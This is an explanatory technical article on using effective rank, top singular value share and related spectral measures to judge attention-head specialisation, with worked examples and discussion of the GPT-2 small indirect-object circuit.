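# Effective rank and top singular value share as measures of attention-head specialisation

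## Attention heads, their weight matrices and the circuits they form

Large language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model still used as a standard test case, has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. What a head does depends on its weight matrices. A matrix's strength can be spread over many directions or concentrated in a few, and effective rank and top singular value share each measure this spread with a single number. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions the matrix uses. Top singular value share is the fraction of the matrix's squared strength in its strongest direction.

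Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts, use such numbers to test whether the heads behind a behaviour are more specialised than other heads. Mechanistic Validity's *B02 — Effective Rank*, a page in an online catalogue of tests for such explanations, describes computing the effective rank of every head, then taking the mean difference between the heads that researchers have tied to a task and all the others. According to the page, a lower value among the task's heads means that they carry out a simpler transformation. Whether this is correct depends on what the matrices do and on what "specialised" means.

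### What a head reads and writes

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, which is 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up. Each layer reads from the vector through a linear map and adds its result back. At the end, the model converts the vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

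The heads in a layer work in parallel and add their outputs separately, so one can study a head on its own. Four matrices define it. The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K each reduce a token's 768 numbers to 64. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives an attention score, and a softmax across tokens turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The value matrix W_V also reduces each token's 768 numbers to 64. The head averages these values, weighted by the attention shares, and the output matrix W_O expands the average back to 768 numbers, which the head adds to the stream of the attending token.

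Elhage and colleagues showed that the four matrices only ever act in two pairs:

W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV = W_O W_V

Token i attends to token j with score x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where x_i and x_j are the two tokens' vectors. The head then writes W_OV x_j, weighted by the share of attention that token i gives to token j. The QK matrix therefore determines where the head takes information from, and the OV matrix determines what it writes. If a head's attention pattern is recorded and held fixed, the rest of its computation is a linear function of the residual stream.

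Another reason to analyse the products is that W_Q's spectrum can change without affecting the head's behaviour. Multiplying W_Q by any invertible 64-by-64 matrix and W_K by the matching inverse transpose can do this, while leaving every attention score and the spectrum of W_QK the same.

Both products are 768 by 768 matrices, but their rank, the number of independent directions in which they can produce output, is at most 64. This is because everything that passes through a head has to pass through 64 numbers, one twelfth of the model's width. Real heads also have constant terms (biases), and a rescaling step called layer normalisation comes before them. Elhage and colleagues fold most of this into the neighbouring weights. Folding doesn't change the model's behaviour, but it does change the entries of the matrices, so two analysts who handle this step differently can get somewhat different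 spectra for the same head.

### Splitting a matrix into single directions

Singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into terms that each read one direction and write one direction:

M = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

Each term multiplies the input's component along v by the strength σ and outputs that amount along u. The v's are perpendicular unit vectors, as are the u's. The strengths are the matrix's singular values, and its spectrum is the list of them from largest to smallest.

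The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (−1, −2) sends the input (1, 1) to (3, −3), which is three times as long and points in a different direction. It sends (1, −1) to (1, 1), which has the same length as the input. The two inputs are perpendicular and so are the two outputs, so these are the two terms of the decomposition, with singular values 3 and 1. Any other input is a combination of these two. For instance, (1, 0) is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), so the matrix sends it to half of (3, −3) plus half of (1, 1), which is (2, −1). Without the weaker term, the matrix would have rows (1.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, −1.5), and its output would depend only on the sum of the two input numbers. The squares of the singular values, 9 and 1, add up to the sum of the squared entries, 10, so a term's squared singular value divided by this sum gives its share of the matrix's total strength.

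A head's OV matrix splits into at most 64 such terms, each of which reads a direction from the attended token and writes a direction to the attending one. In the QK matrix, each term pairs a direction in the attending token's vector with a direction in the attended token's vector, and raises the score when both are present. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) splits the attention scores of GPT-2 small in this way. For a given pair of tokens, 20 or fewer terms were usually enough to account for the score, and often two or three were. The terms needed varied with the input. The spectrum of a weight matrix therefore describes what a head can use, but a single prompt may use little of it.

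Singular values are never negative, so a matrix and its negative have the same singular values, and neither effective rank nor top singular value share can tell them apart. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it maps onto itself, and a negative eigenvalue means that the matrix reverses that direction. Elhage and colleagues used positive eigenvalues as evidence that a head copies the tokens it attends to. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads, though the researchers caution that positive eigenvalues do not prove copying.

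### A circuit for indirect object identification

A circuit is a subset of a model's components responsible for some behaviour. The best-known example concerns unfinished prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such prompts from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the repeated one. GPT-2 small scored the right name higher on 99.3% of more than 100,000 prompts, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues attributed most of this performance to 26 of the model's 144 heads, which they grouped into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero.

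| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first and signal the repetition by this other route |
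| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the end of the prompt, attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as name movers do, but lower the score of the name |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

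Two kinds of intervention produced this list. One is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. The crude version sets a head's output to zero, but later parts of the network may rely on the head's average output as a constant, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method. They instead replaced the output with its mean over prompts that used the same template but contained three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name the head was carrying while keeping the information that it was carrying a name.

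Patching replaces an activation with the one the model computed on a different prompt. Wang and colleagues refined this into path patching, which limits the change to a chosen route, such as from one head directly to the logits. They began at the output and worked backwards. Patching the direct route from head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 to the logits sharply reduced the logit difference, and they identified these heads as the name movers. They then searched for heads that influence the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads. Tracing the values of the S-inhibition heads led them to the duplicate token and induction heads, and tracing the keys of the induction heads led them to the previous token heads.

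They also tested the weights directly by passing name tokens through each name mover's OV matrix and checking whether the same name was among the five highest logits. This happened in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Which heads belong to the circuit is less certain than the figure of 26 suggests. When Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit, it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, and every head in it had an effect of at least 1% in some test. But when they ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They chose the eight backup heads using a 2% cut-off that they call arbitrary. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found sets that left a gap of up to 3.09 between their logit differences,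 compared with an original logit difference of 3.56.

Independent work supports the core of the list. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) analyses the same task using learned features, which are directions in the model's activations that a separate network picks out. It identifies 9.6 and 9.9 as name movers and 5.5 and 6.9 as induction heads, along with a few heads, such as 3.2, that are not in the original circuit. If GPT-2 small is divided into 26 circuit heads and 118 background heads, the name movers can therefore be safely counted as circuit heads, but some of the backups could have been classed as background.

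### Four meanings of "specialised"

In work on weight spectra, a specialised head is one whose QK or OV matrix has a concentrated spectrum. This usage is based on the idea, stated in Mechanistic Validity's *B01 — SVD / Spectral Analysis*, that a head with a single interpretable operation, such as copying the previous token, will have one or two dominant singular values, while a head with several superposed operations will have a flatter spectrum. One can compute this concentration from the weights without running the model.

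Others call a head specialised when its attention is selective. The name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) measures selectivity as the ratio of a head's attention on a target position to what that position would get if the head attended evenly. It assigns a head to a class, such as induction or previous token, only if the ratio exceeds 30. A concentrated QK spectrum does not imply selective attention. Both spectral measures ignore the overall size of a matrix, so a QK matrix whose only nonzero singular value is tiny counts as perfectly concentrated, even though its scores are all close to zero and the head attends almost evenly.

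In a third, causal usage, a head is specialised if ablating it damages one task and leaves others alone. Circuit membership does not establish this, because it is based on experiments with one task. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on random tokens repeated in the same order, which include no indirect objects, and found that most of the name movers, backups included, still pushed towards the correct next token, while the two negative name movers pushed against it. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) includes the same pair, 10.7 and 11.10, among the heads that earlier studies had linked to factual answers. Comparing circuit heads with background heads can therefore show at most whether spectra correlate with importance for the chosen task. Showing that they correlate with importance for that task only would require ablating the same heads on several tasks.

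Finally, a head may count as specialised because it differs from its neighbours. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a one-layer model whose two heads divide the task. One head's OV matrix mostly copies, while the other's mixes additive and contrastive contributions. The most negative eigenvalues of their QK matrices also differ, at about −5.2 and −17.5.

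Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, formalise this sense. In their simplified model, all heads first align with the average direction of the signal, then specialise by picking up different directions, though some may stay redundant. Each head scores tokens along a single direction throughout, so the heads specialise even though none can narrow to fewer directions. Conversely, two identical heads with rank-one matrices have the most concentrated spectra possible but do not differ.

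None of the other three properties follows by definition from a concentrated spectrum, so researchers have to check in trained models whether they occur together. Mechanistic Validity itself cautions that a low-rank head may be irrelevant and a high-rank head critical. Xu's results give some reason to doubt that the properties coincide, although they concern the spectra of head outputs, not weights. Xu ranked heads by the effective rank of their outputs, accumulated over training, and took a high value, not a low one, as the sign of specialised work. In models with about a billion active parameters, the highest-ranked heads were mainly general-purpose heads in the first two layers. Xu had to measure attention patterns and then ablate heads to find the ones that a task depended on.

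## How effective rank and top singular value share are calculated

Both measures start from each direction's share of the squared strength of a head's QK or OV matrix:

pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ₆₄²)

A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such shares, which add up to one.

### Definitions and limiting cases

The top singular value share is the largest share, p₁. It ranges from 1/64 (about 0.016), when all 64 directions are equally strong, to 1, when a single direction carries all the strength.

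Effective rank takes every share into account:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The expression in brackets is the Shannon entropy of the shares, which is zero when one share is 1 and grows as the shares become more even. A share of zero adds nothing to it. If k directions have equal shares and the rest have none, the entropy is ln k and its exponential, the effective rank, is k. For any other spectrum, the effective rank is the number of equally strong directions that would have the same entropy. It ranges from 1 to 64 for a head in GPT-2 small and need not be a whole number.

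The two-by-two matrix from the previous section, with singular values 3 and 1, has shares of 0.9 and 0.1, so its top share is 0.9. The entropy is 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325, so the effective rank is exp(0.325), or about 1.38. This is below 2 because one of the matrix's two independent directions is much weaker than the other.

Like rescaling, transposing the matrix or rotating the space that it reads from or writes to changes neither measure.

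### Plain or squared singular values

Roy and Vetterli introduced the measure to signal processing in *The Effective Rank* (2007). They wanted a continuous version of rank for problems where one adjusts parameters until a matrix loses rank, because ordinary rank takes only whole values and gradient-based methods cannot minimise it. Their definition also takes the exponential of an entropy, but it divides each singular value by the sum of the singular values without squaring. With singular values of 3 and 1, this gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25 and an effective rank of 1.75, compared with 1.38 when the values are squared. Squaring widens the ratio between larger and smaller singular values, in this case from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1, so the squared version is never higher than the plain one.

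Roy and Vetterli proved that their measure lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. It equals 1 only if there is a single nonzero singular value, and it equals the rank only if all the nonzero singular values are equal. The squared version has the same properties, because using the squared singular values of a matrix M amounts to using the plain singular values of MᵀM, which has the same rank as M. Thépaut and Verzelen (2021) point out this equivalence for a whole family of such measures in *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix*.

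The versions based on plain and squared singular values share one name partly because many researchers apply Roy and Vetterli's formula to a covariance matrix. The singular values of that matrix are, up to a constant, the squared singular values of the centred data, so the result is the same as applying the squared version to the centred data matrix. *It's the Geometry, Not the Model* (2026) uses the covariance matrix for brain-connectivity data, while *OpticalRec* (2026), on recommender systems, uses the plain singular values of a matrix of representations. Both papers call the result effective rank.

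There is a good argument for squaring the singular values of weight matrices. Roy and Vetterli interpreted their measure using R independent random vectors of length m, whose variance along direction i is σᵢ. Taking one component from each vector gives m^R possible products. By a result Campbell published in 1960, only some number K of these products matter when R is large, and K^(1/R) approaches the effective rank. The measure is therefore the average number of significant dimensions per vector. An OV matrix multiplies the component of its input along vᵢ by σᵢ. If its inputs are random vectors that vary equally in every direction, the variance of its output along uᵢ is proportional to σᵢ², so the squared version of the measure gives the number of significant output dimensions. Real residual stream vectors do not vary equally in every direction, which is one reason a head's output spectrum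 can differ from its weight spectrum.

Mechanistic Validity uses the squared version for every head's QK and OV matrices. Below, "effective rank" means this version unless the text specifies plain singular values.

### Participation ratio, stable rank and condition number

The participation ratio is one over the sum of the squared shares:

participation ratio = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

Like effective rank, the participation ratio equals k when k directions have equal shares and the rest have none. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses both to measure how varied language models' answers are, and traces the participation ratio to work by Bell and Dean in 1970.

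Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, which makes it the reciprocal of the top share, 1/p₁. A top share of 0.5 is therefore equivalent to a stable rank of 2. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, explain that stable rank is appealing because a tiny change to a matrix can change its ordinary rank but barely affects its stable rank. In their example, each singular value of a matrix is half the one before. The matrix has full rank because all its singular values are positive, but its stable rank is at most 4/3.

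These measures always come in the same order:

effective rank ≥ participation ratio ≥ stable rank

This is because each measure is one over a typical share. Stable rank uses the largest share. The participation ratio uses the average share, with each share weighted by its own size, since Σ pᵢ² is Σ pᵢ × pᵢ. Effective rank uses the geometric mean with the same weights, since exp(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) is the product of the shares, each raised to the power pᵢ. The geometric mean is never above the arithmetic mean, which is never above the largest share. Taking reciprocals reverses this order. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) derives the inequality between effective rank and participation ratio by an equivalent argument using Jensen's inequality. All three measures agree when the nonzero shares are equal.

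*Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020) places effective rank, the participation ratio and stable rank in one family, the exponentials of the Rényi entropies. Rényi entropies of higher order give more weight to the largest shares. Effective rank has order 1, the participation ratio order 2, and stable rank infinite order. Ordinary rank, which counts every nonzero direction equally, has order 0.

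The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. It is outside this family because it depends on the weakest direction, which hardly affects the other measures, and not at all on anything in between. A 768-by-768 QK matrix has at least 704 singular values of zero, so its condition number is infinite unless one restricts the calculation to the 64 that can be nonzero. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, an unfinished blog post, does this for GPT-2 and reports a typical value of about 4. It divides squared singular values, so the usual condition number would be about 2. Its figure runs into the millions for some larger models. This could mean that a few directions have almost no strength, not necessarily that the strength is concentrated in a few.

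### Worked examples with 64 directions

In the spiked spectrum, an example with 64 directions, one direction holds half of the matrix's squared strength and the other 63 share the rest equally, at 0.0079 each. Its top share is 0.5, so its stable rank is 1/0.5 = 2. The squared shares add up to 0.25 + 0.004 = 0.254, so its participation ratio is 1/0.254 = 3.9. Its entropy is 0.5 × ln 2 + 0.5 × ln 126 = 2.765, so its effective rank is exp(2.765) = 15.9.

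In a second matrix, two directions each hold half of the squared strength and the other 62 hold none. The top share is again 0.5, but effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank are all 2.

The last column of the table uses the plain singular values of the spiked spectrum. The largest is √63, or 7.94, times as large as each of the others. If each of the others is counted as 1, the singular values add up to 7.94 + 63 = 70.94, and the largest has a share of only 0.11.

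| Measure | Spiked spectrum | Two equal directions | Spiked spectrum, plain singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top share | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| One over the top share | 2.0 | 2.0 | 8.9 |
| Participation ratio | 3.9 | 2.0 | 39.9 |
| Exponential of the entropy | 15.9 | 2.0 | 56.3 |
| Condition number | 7.9 | infinite | 7.9 |

The same matrix thus has an effective rank of 56.3 with plain singular values and 15.9 with squared ones. From the plain version, an analyst would conclude that the head uses most of its 64 directions about equally, although one direction has as much squared strength as all the others together. Both figures are correct, but one cannot compare a plain value for one head with a squared value for another.

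Reproducing a matrix with an effective rank of 15.9 can also take more than 16 directions. The 16 strongest directions of the spiked spectrum hold only 62% of its squared strength, and it takes 52 to reach 90%. Del Giudice similarly warns that a data ellipsoid with an effective dimensionality of exactly 2 can look nothing like a flat disc.

### Why both measures are needed

The top share depends only on how the strongest direction compares with the total, not on how the remaining strength is distributed. For this reason, Del Giudice considers its reciprocal, stable rank, too insensitive for most practical purposes. This is a fair criticism of stable rank as a count of dimensions, but the top share is the right measure of whether a single direction dominates a head.

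Effective rank is much more sensitive to the tail of weak directions than the top share or the participation ratio. If a tenth of the squared strength in the matrix with two equal directions is spread over the other 62, the top share falls only from 0.5 to 0.45 and the participation ratio rises from 2 to 2.5, but effective rank almost doubles, from 2 to 3.9. A head with two strong directions and a little diffuse noise can therefore have the same effective rank as a head with four equally strong directions and no noise.

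The range of possible effective ranks depends on the top share. With 64 directions and a top share of 0.9, effective rank must lie between 1.4 and 2.1, so calculating it adds little information. With a top share of 0.5, it can be anywhere from 2 to 15.9, and the first two examples in the table are these extremes. With a top share of 0.1, the range is 10 to 57.6. Effective rank doesn't determine the top share either. Sixteen equal directions have an effective rank of 16, almost the same as the spiked spectrum, but their top share is 0.06 instead of 0.5. Circuit heads and background heads could therefore have the same average effective rank but different top shares.

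The participation ratio is a compromise between the two. It lies between the stable rank and the square of the stable rank, so the top share constrains it more tightly than it constrains effective rank. The participation ratio is probably the least necessary of the three for a model like GPT-2. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* found that it and the spectral entropy follow a tight curve across GPT-2's heads, and concluded that one of them is enough for most purposes in that model. The post cautions that this may not hold for other architectures, and its comparison did not include the top share.

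Mechanistic Validity also suggests reporting ratios such as σ₁/σ₂, and takes a high value to mean that a single term dominates. The spiked spectrum shows how this can mislead, since its σ₁/σ₂ is 7.9 but half of its squared strength lies outside the top direction. This happens because the ratio compares the strongest direction only with the second strongest, not with all the others combined as the top share does.

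### The same names for different measures

Papers use the name "participation ratio" for different quantities. Xu, who works with the spectra of head outputs, uses it for the exponential of the entropy of the squared shares, which is effective rank. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* uses it in the standard sense. For the spiked spectrum, Xu's participation ratio would be 15.9, while the standard one is 3.9, so the values in the two papers are not directly comparable.

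*The Order Is The Message* (2026) has the opposite mismatch. Its "effective rank" is the square of the sum of the singular values divided by the sum of their squares, which is the participation ratio of the plain shares and would be 39.9 for the spiked spectrum. It also uses plain singular values for its top share, which would be 0.11 for a direction that holds half of the squared strength. Ipsen and Saibaba note that stable rank is also sometimes called "effective rank". Thépaut and Verzelen use the term for the whole family, which includes every count in the first and last columns of the table except the condition number. These counts range from 2.0 to 56.3 for the same matrix. To interpret a reported value, a reader needs to know its formula and whether the shares come from plain or squared singular values.

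### Why the factors' spectra are not enough

It also matters which matrix the singular values come from. *The Order Is The Message* averages its measures over the query, key and value weight matrices, not over their products. These separate spectra depend partly on an arbitrary choice, because an invertible matrix A applied to W_Q cancels against its inverse transpose applied to W_K:

(A W_Q)ᵀ (Aᵀ)⁻¹ W_K = W_Qᵀ Aᵀ (Aᵀ)⁻¹ W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

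Doubling all of W_Q and halving all of W_K is one such change, and it leaves every share the same, but uneven rescaling changes the shares. Suppose the 64 rows of W_Q are perpendicular and have length 1, and the same is true of W_K. Then W_Q, W_K and the QK matrix all have an effective rank of 64. If we multiply the first row of W_Q by √63 and divide the first row of W_K by √63, the two changes cancel in the QK matrix, because it is a sum of 64 terms that each combine one query row with the matching key row. The head attends exactly as before, and its QK matrix still has an effective rank of 64. But W_Q now has the spiked spectrum, with a top share of 0.5 and an effective rank of 15.9, so an analyst who looked only at the query weights would call the head concentrated. The effective rank of W_K is 63.1.

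Ipsen and Saibaba show that larger distortions are possible, since multiplying by an invertible matrix can raise stable rank to its maximum or lower it to its minimum. The spectra of the separate factors may still interest someone studying how training changed the stored weights, but they don't determine what the head does. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, raise a related objection to the composition score, which measures how strongly one head's output feeds into another head. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two heads' matrices leaves their product unchanged but changes the norms in the score's denominator.

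One way to remove the arbitrariness is to split the product evenly. In the interpretability library TransformerLens, *transformer_lens.FactoredMatrix* has a function that rewrites a product so that each factor's singular values are the square roots of the product's. Squaring them gives the product's plain singular values, so the effective rank of either balanced factor equals the plain-value effective rank of the product, which is 56.3 for the spiked spectrum.

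### Getting the spectrum from a 64-by-64 core

Decomposing a 768-by-768 matrix for every head is wasteful, because at most 64 of its singular values can be nonzero. A shorter route is to split each weight matrix into a part that only sets directions and a part that holds the strengths:

W_Qᵀ = U_Q S_Q and W_Kᵀ = U_K S_K

Here U_Q and U_K are 768 by 64 and have perpendicular columns of length 1, while S_Q and S_K are 64 by 64. A standard QR decomposition produces both parts. The QK matrix is then

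W_QK = U_Q (S_Q S_Kᵀ) U_Kᵀ

The outer matrices place the 64-dimensional core in the larger space without stretching anything, so the full QK matrix has the same singular values as the core S_Q S_Kᵀ, plus 704 zeros. The same method works for the OV matrix, using W_O and W_Vᵀ. The work needed to decompose a square matrix grows roughly with the cube of its width, so decomposing the core takes about 1/1,700 of the work of decomposing the full matrix, although the two QR decompositions offset part of this reduction. TransformerLens stores a product as its two factors and can decompose it efficiently in this form.

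The participation ratio can be calculated without a decomposition. The eigenvalues of the 64-by-64 matrix G = (W_Q W_Qᵀ)(W_K W_Kᵀ) are the squared singular values of the QK matrix. The trace of G (the sum of its diagonal entries) is therefore the sum of the squared singular values, and the trace of G² is the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values. The participation ratio is the square of the trace of G divided by the trace of G².

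Multiplying the factors in reverse order, as W_K W_Qᵀ, also gives a 64-by-64 matrix, but it does not preserve the singular values of the QK matrix. It does preserve the nonzero eigenvalues, as the TransformerLens documentation explains, so the same reversal works for the eigenvalue test of copying when applied to the OV factors. For example, if a head of dimension 1 has a query that reads only the first coordinate of the residual stream and a key that reads only the second, its QK matrix has one singular value of 1, but the reverse product is zero. This mistake is easy to make because conventions differ. Mechanistic Validity, for instance, writes the QK product as W_QᵀW_K but gives its size as head dimension by head dimension. In software that stores W_Q and W_K as 768-by-64 matrices, this formula produces a 64-by-64 matrix whose spectrum is not that of the head's attention scores. The correct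 product in that case is W_Q W_Kᵀ.

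## Spectra of weights and spectra of head outputs

Researchers calculate effective rank and top singular value share both from a head's weights and from its outputs on a set of prompts. The weight spectrum describes which directions the head can use and how strongly, while the output spectrum describes which directions it wrote on those prompts. The two can differ greatly. For instance, a head whose OV matrix has 64 equally strong directions will still write in a single direction if it reads the same vector in every prompt.

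*Structural Evidence*, another page in the Mechanistic Validity catalogue, treats this as a difference between capacity and use. Weights can rule out a role for a head, because a head cannot write a direction that its OV matrix does not produce. But they cannot show that the head plays a role, since a head with the right matrix for moving names may never receive inputs that activate it. *The Entropic Bound for Transformers* (2026) similarly argues that neither the rank nor the effective rank of a QK matrix determines a model's capacity for a task, because attention scores also depend on the inputs.

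### Weighting the spectrum by the inputs

Scaling a weight matrix by how strongly real inputs occupy each direction turns its weight spectrum into an output spectrum. If z₁ to z_N are the attention-weighted averages of the token vectors that a head reads at N positions in the prompts, its outputs are yₙ = W_OV zₙ. The squared strength of the outputs in each direction comes from averaging the products yₙyₙᵀ:

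(1/N) Σ yₙyₙᵀ = W_OV C W_OVᵀ, where C = (1/N) Σ zₙzₙᵀ

The matrix C records how strongly the inputs occupy each direction and which directions tend to occur together. It has a square root, C^(1/2), so

W_OV C W_OVᵀ = (W_OV C^(1/2)) (W_OV C^(1/2))ᵀ

The squared singular values of W_OV C^(1/2) are therefore 1/N times those of the output matrix. Multiplying them all by 1/N does not change their shares, so the two matrices have the same effective rank and top share.

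If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong in every direction, the output spectrum has the same shares as the weight spectrum. If they are uncorrelated along the OV matrix's input singular vectors vᵢ but stronger along some than others, each singular value σᵢ becomes σᵢsᵢ in the output spectrum, where sᵢ is the root-mean-square size of the inputs along vᵢ.

The two-by-two matrix from the earlier sections multiplies inputs along (1, 1) by 3 and inputs along (1, −1) by 1. Suppose its inputs have a typical size of 1/30 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). The outputs then have strengths of 3 × 1/30 = 0.1 and 1 × 1 = 1. Their squares are 0.01 and 1, so the direction that holds 90% of the squared strength in the weights contributes only 1% of the squared strength in the outputs. Effective rank changes little, from 1.38 to 1.06, because both spectra are concentrated, but neither measure shows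 that they are concentrated in different directions.

With more directions, effective rank can also move a long way, either up or down:

| Weight spectrum | Inputs | Effective rank of weights | Effective rank of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths 3 and 1 | 30 times smaller along the stronger direction | 1.38 | 1.06 |
| Spiked spectrum, 64 directions | 100 times smaller along the strongest direction | 15.9 | 63.0 |
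| 64 equal directions | All along one direction | 64 | 1 |

C depends on the head's attention as well as on the text, because each z is an average weighted by the attention pattern. A head's output spectrum therefore reflects both its QK matrix and its OV matrix.

The QK matrix has inputs on both sides. If the rows of X are the token vectors of a text, the head's scores form the table X W_QK Xᵀ. This table includes pairs in which the attended token comes later, which GPT-2 masks out. By the same argument, the table's singular values are those of C^(1/2) W_QK C^(1/2) up to a constant factor, where C now describes the token vectors themselves.

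Adding the same number to all of a token's attention scores doesn't change where it attends, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. A direction along which all the attended tokens have the same value therefore has no effect on attention, however large its singular value. On the attended tokens' side of the matrix, C should measure how much the tokens vary around their mean, not their overall size.

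### Removing the directions that inputs do not use

Two methods apply this idea to real heads, one to save memory and the other to find out how many directions each head needs. *AttSVD* (Abdali, Ko and Cameron, 2026) compresses the keys that a model stores for earlier tokens. It first weights the keys by multiplying them by the square root of the queries' version of C, which gives a matrix with the same singular values as the table of scores. The paper tests this on an artificial head whose queries had only small components along the strongest directions of its keys. Keeping the four strongest directions of the raw keys left a relative error of 0.98 in the attention scores, so almost all the useful information was lost. Keeping the four strongest directions after weighting reduced the error to 0.27. In a head from SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, keeping half of the directions gave an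 error of 0.141 without weighting and 0.013 with it.

Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, work with the QK matrix itself. They score each of its directions by

importanceᵢ = σᵢ × √(variance of tokens along uᵢ × variance of tokens along vᵢ)

where uᵢ is the direction in the attending token's vector and vᵢ the direction in the attended token's. They then remove the least important directions and measure how well the model still performs. In layers 4 to 7 of RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer language model, removing directions by singular value alone reduced its score on a news question-answering task from 70.81 to 20.73 out of 100. Removing them by the weighted score left it at 59.77, even though this kept about ten fewer directions per head. Many directions with large singular values were evidently of little use for the task. The difference was much smaller in an image classifier,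 at most 0.74 percentage points.

The formula can underestimate the importance of some directions. If every attending token has the same nonzero value along uᵢ, the variance of that value is zero, so the computed importance is zero. But the direction still raises the score of any attended token that has a large component along vᵢ. This happens in a head that attends to the same kind of token from every position. Using the mean square on the attending side and the variance only on the attended side would avoid the problem. The formula also ignores correlations between directions, which C includes.

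Even a correctly weighted spectrum measures how much a direction affects attention scores but not how much the model's answer depends on it. When Sanyal and colleagues discarded 30% of the total importance in the last four layers of RoBERTa-base, heads kept an average of 29 of their 64 directions, and the score on another question-answering task fell only from 83.01 to 82.85. Discarding the same proportion in layers 4 to 7 reduced the score to 52.23.

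### How much of the rank budget real text uses

The weights of most heads span many directions. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that all the query, key, value and output matrices in GPT-2 small have full rank, 64, and that their mean effective rank is fairly close to 64. Some heads have noticeably lower effective rank, especially in their output matrices.

Real text appears to use far fewer directions than the weights allow. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) compares the QK weight matrix of every head in five models with the corresponding matrix measured on text. It defines effective rank as the number of directions needed to reach a given share of the variance. In the three models with a head dimension of 128, the median head needed 66 to 75 directions for its weights but only 10 or 11 for the matrix measured on text. The count on text hardly changed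 from one text to another.

This gap does not show that training made the heads selective. Residual stream vectors vary far more in some directions than in others, so even a random QK matrix would probably need fewer directions on real text than its own spectrum suggests. To separate the head's effect from that of its inputs, one would have to run random matrices on the same text.

Most of the models in this comparison use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. A head in these models has a different QK matrix for each distance between two tokens, and the product of the query and key weights is the matrix for a distance of zero. Sanyal and colleagues point out that rotation adds no rank and does not let the head read new directions, but it does change how strongly the head combines the directions it already reads. The weight spectrum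 is therefore only an approximation in rotary models, while in GPT-2 small it needs no correction for rotation.

Measurements of outputs also suggest that attention uses few directions. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) measures the combined output of all the heads in a layer. Keeping 39.1% of its dimensions recovered more than 99% of the performance lost when the output is set to zero. MLP outputs needed 95.3%. The output matrix W_O was responsible for much of the concentration in attention outputs, so a head's output can have a different effective rank before and after W_O.

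Directions that hold little strength may still be necessary. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026), many QK matrices reached 90% of their squared strength with relatively few directions, but cutting the key and value projections below the full head dimension ruined the models' text. This result seems to conflict with the small losses in AttSVD and SVD-Attention. The choice of directions and layers probably explains part of the difference, since AttSVD weights directions by their use and SVD-Attention also avoids the layers where cutting does the most damage.

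### Keys need fewer directions than values

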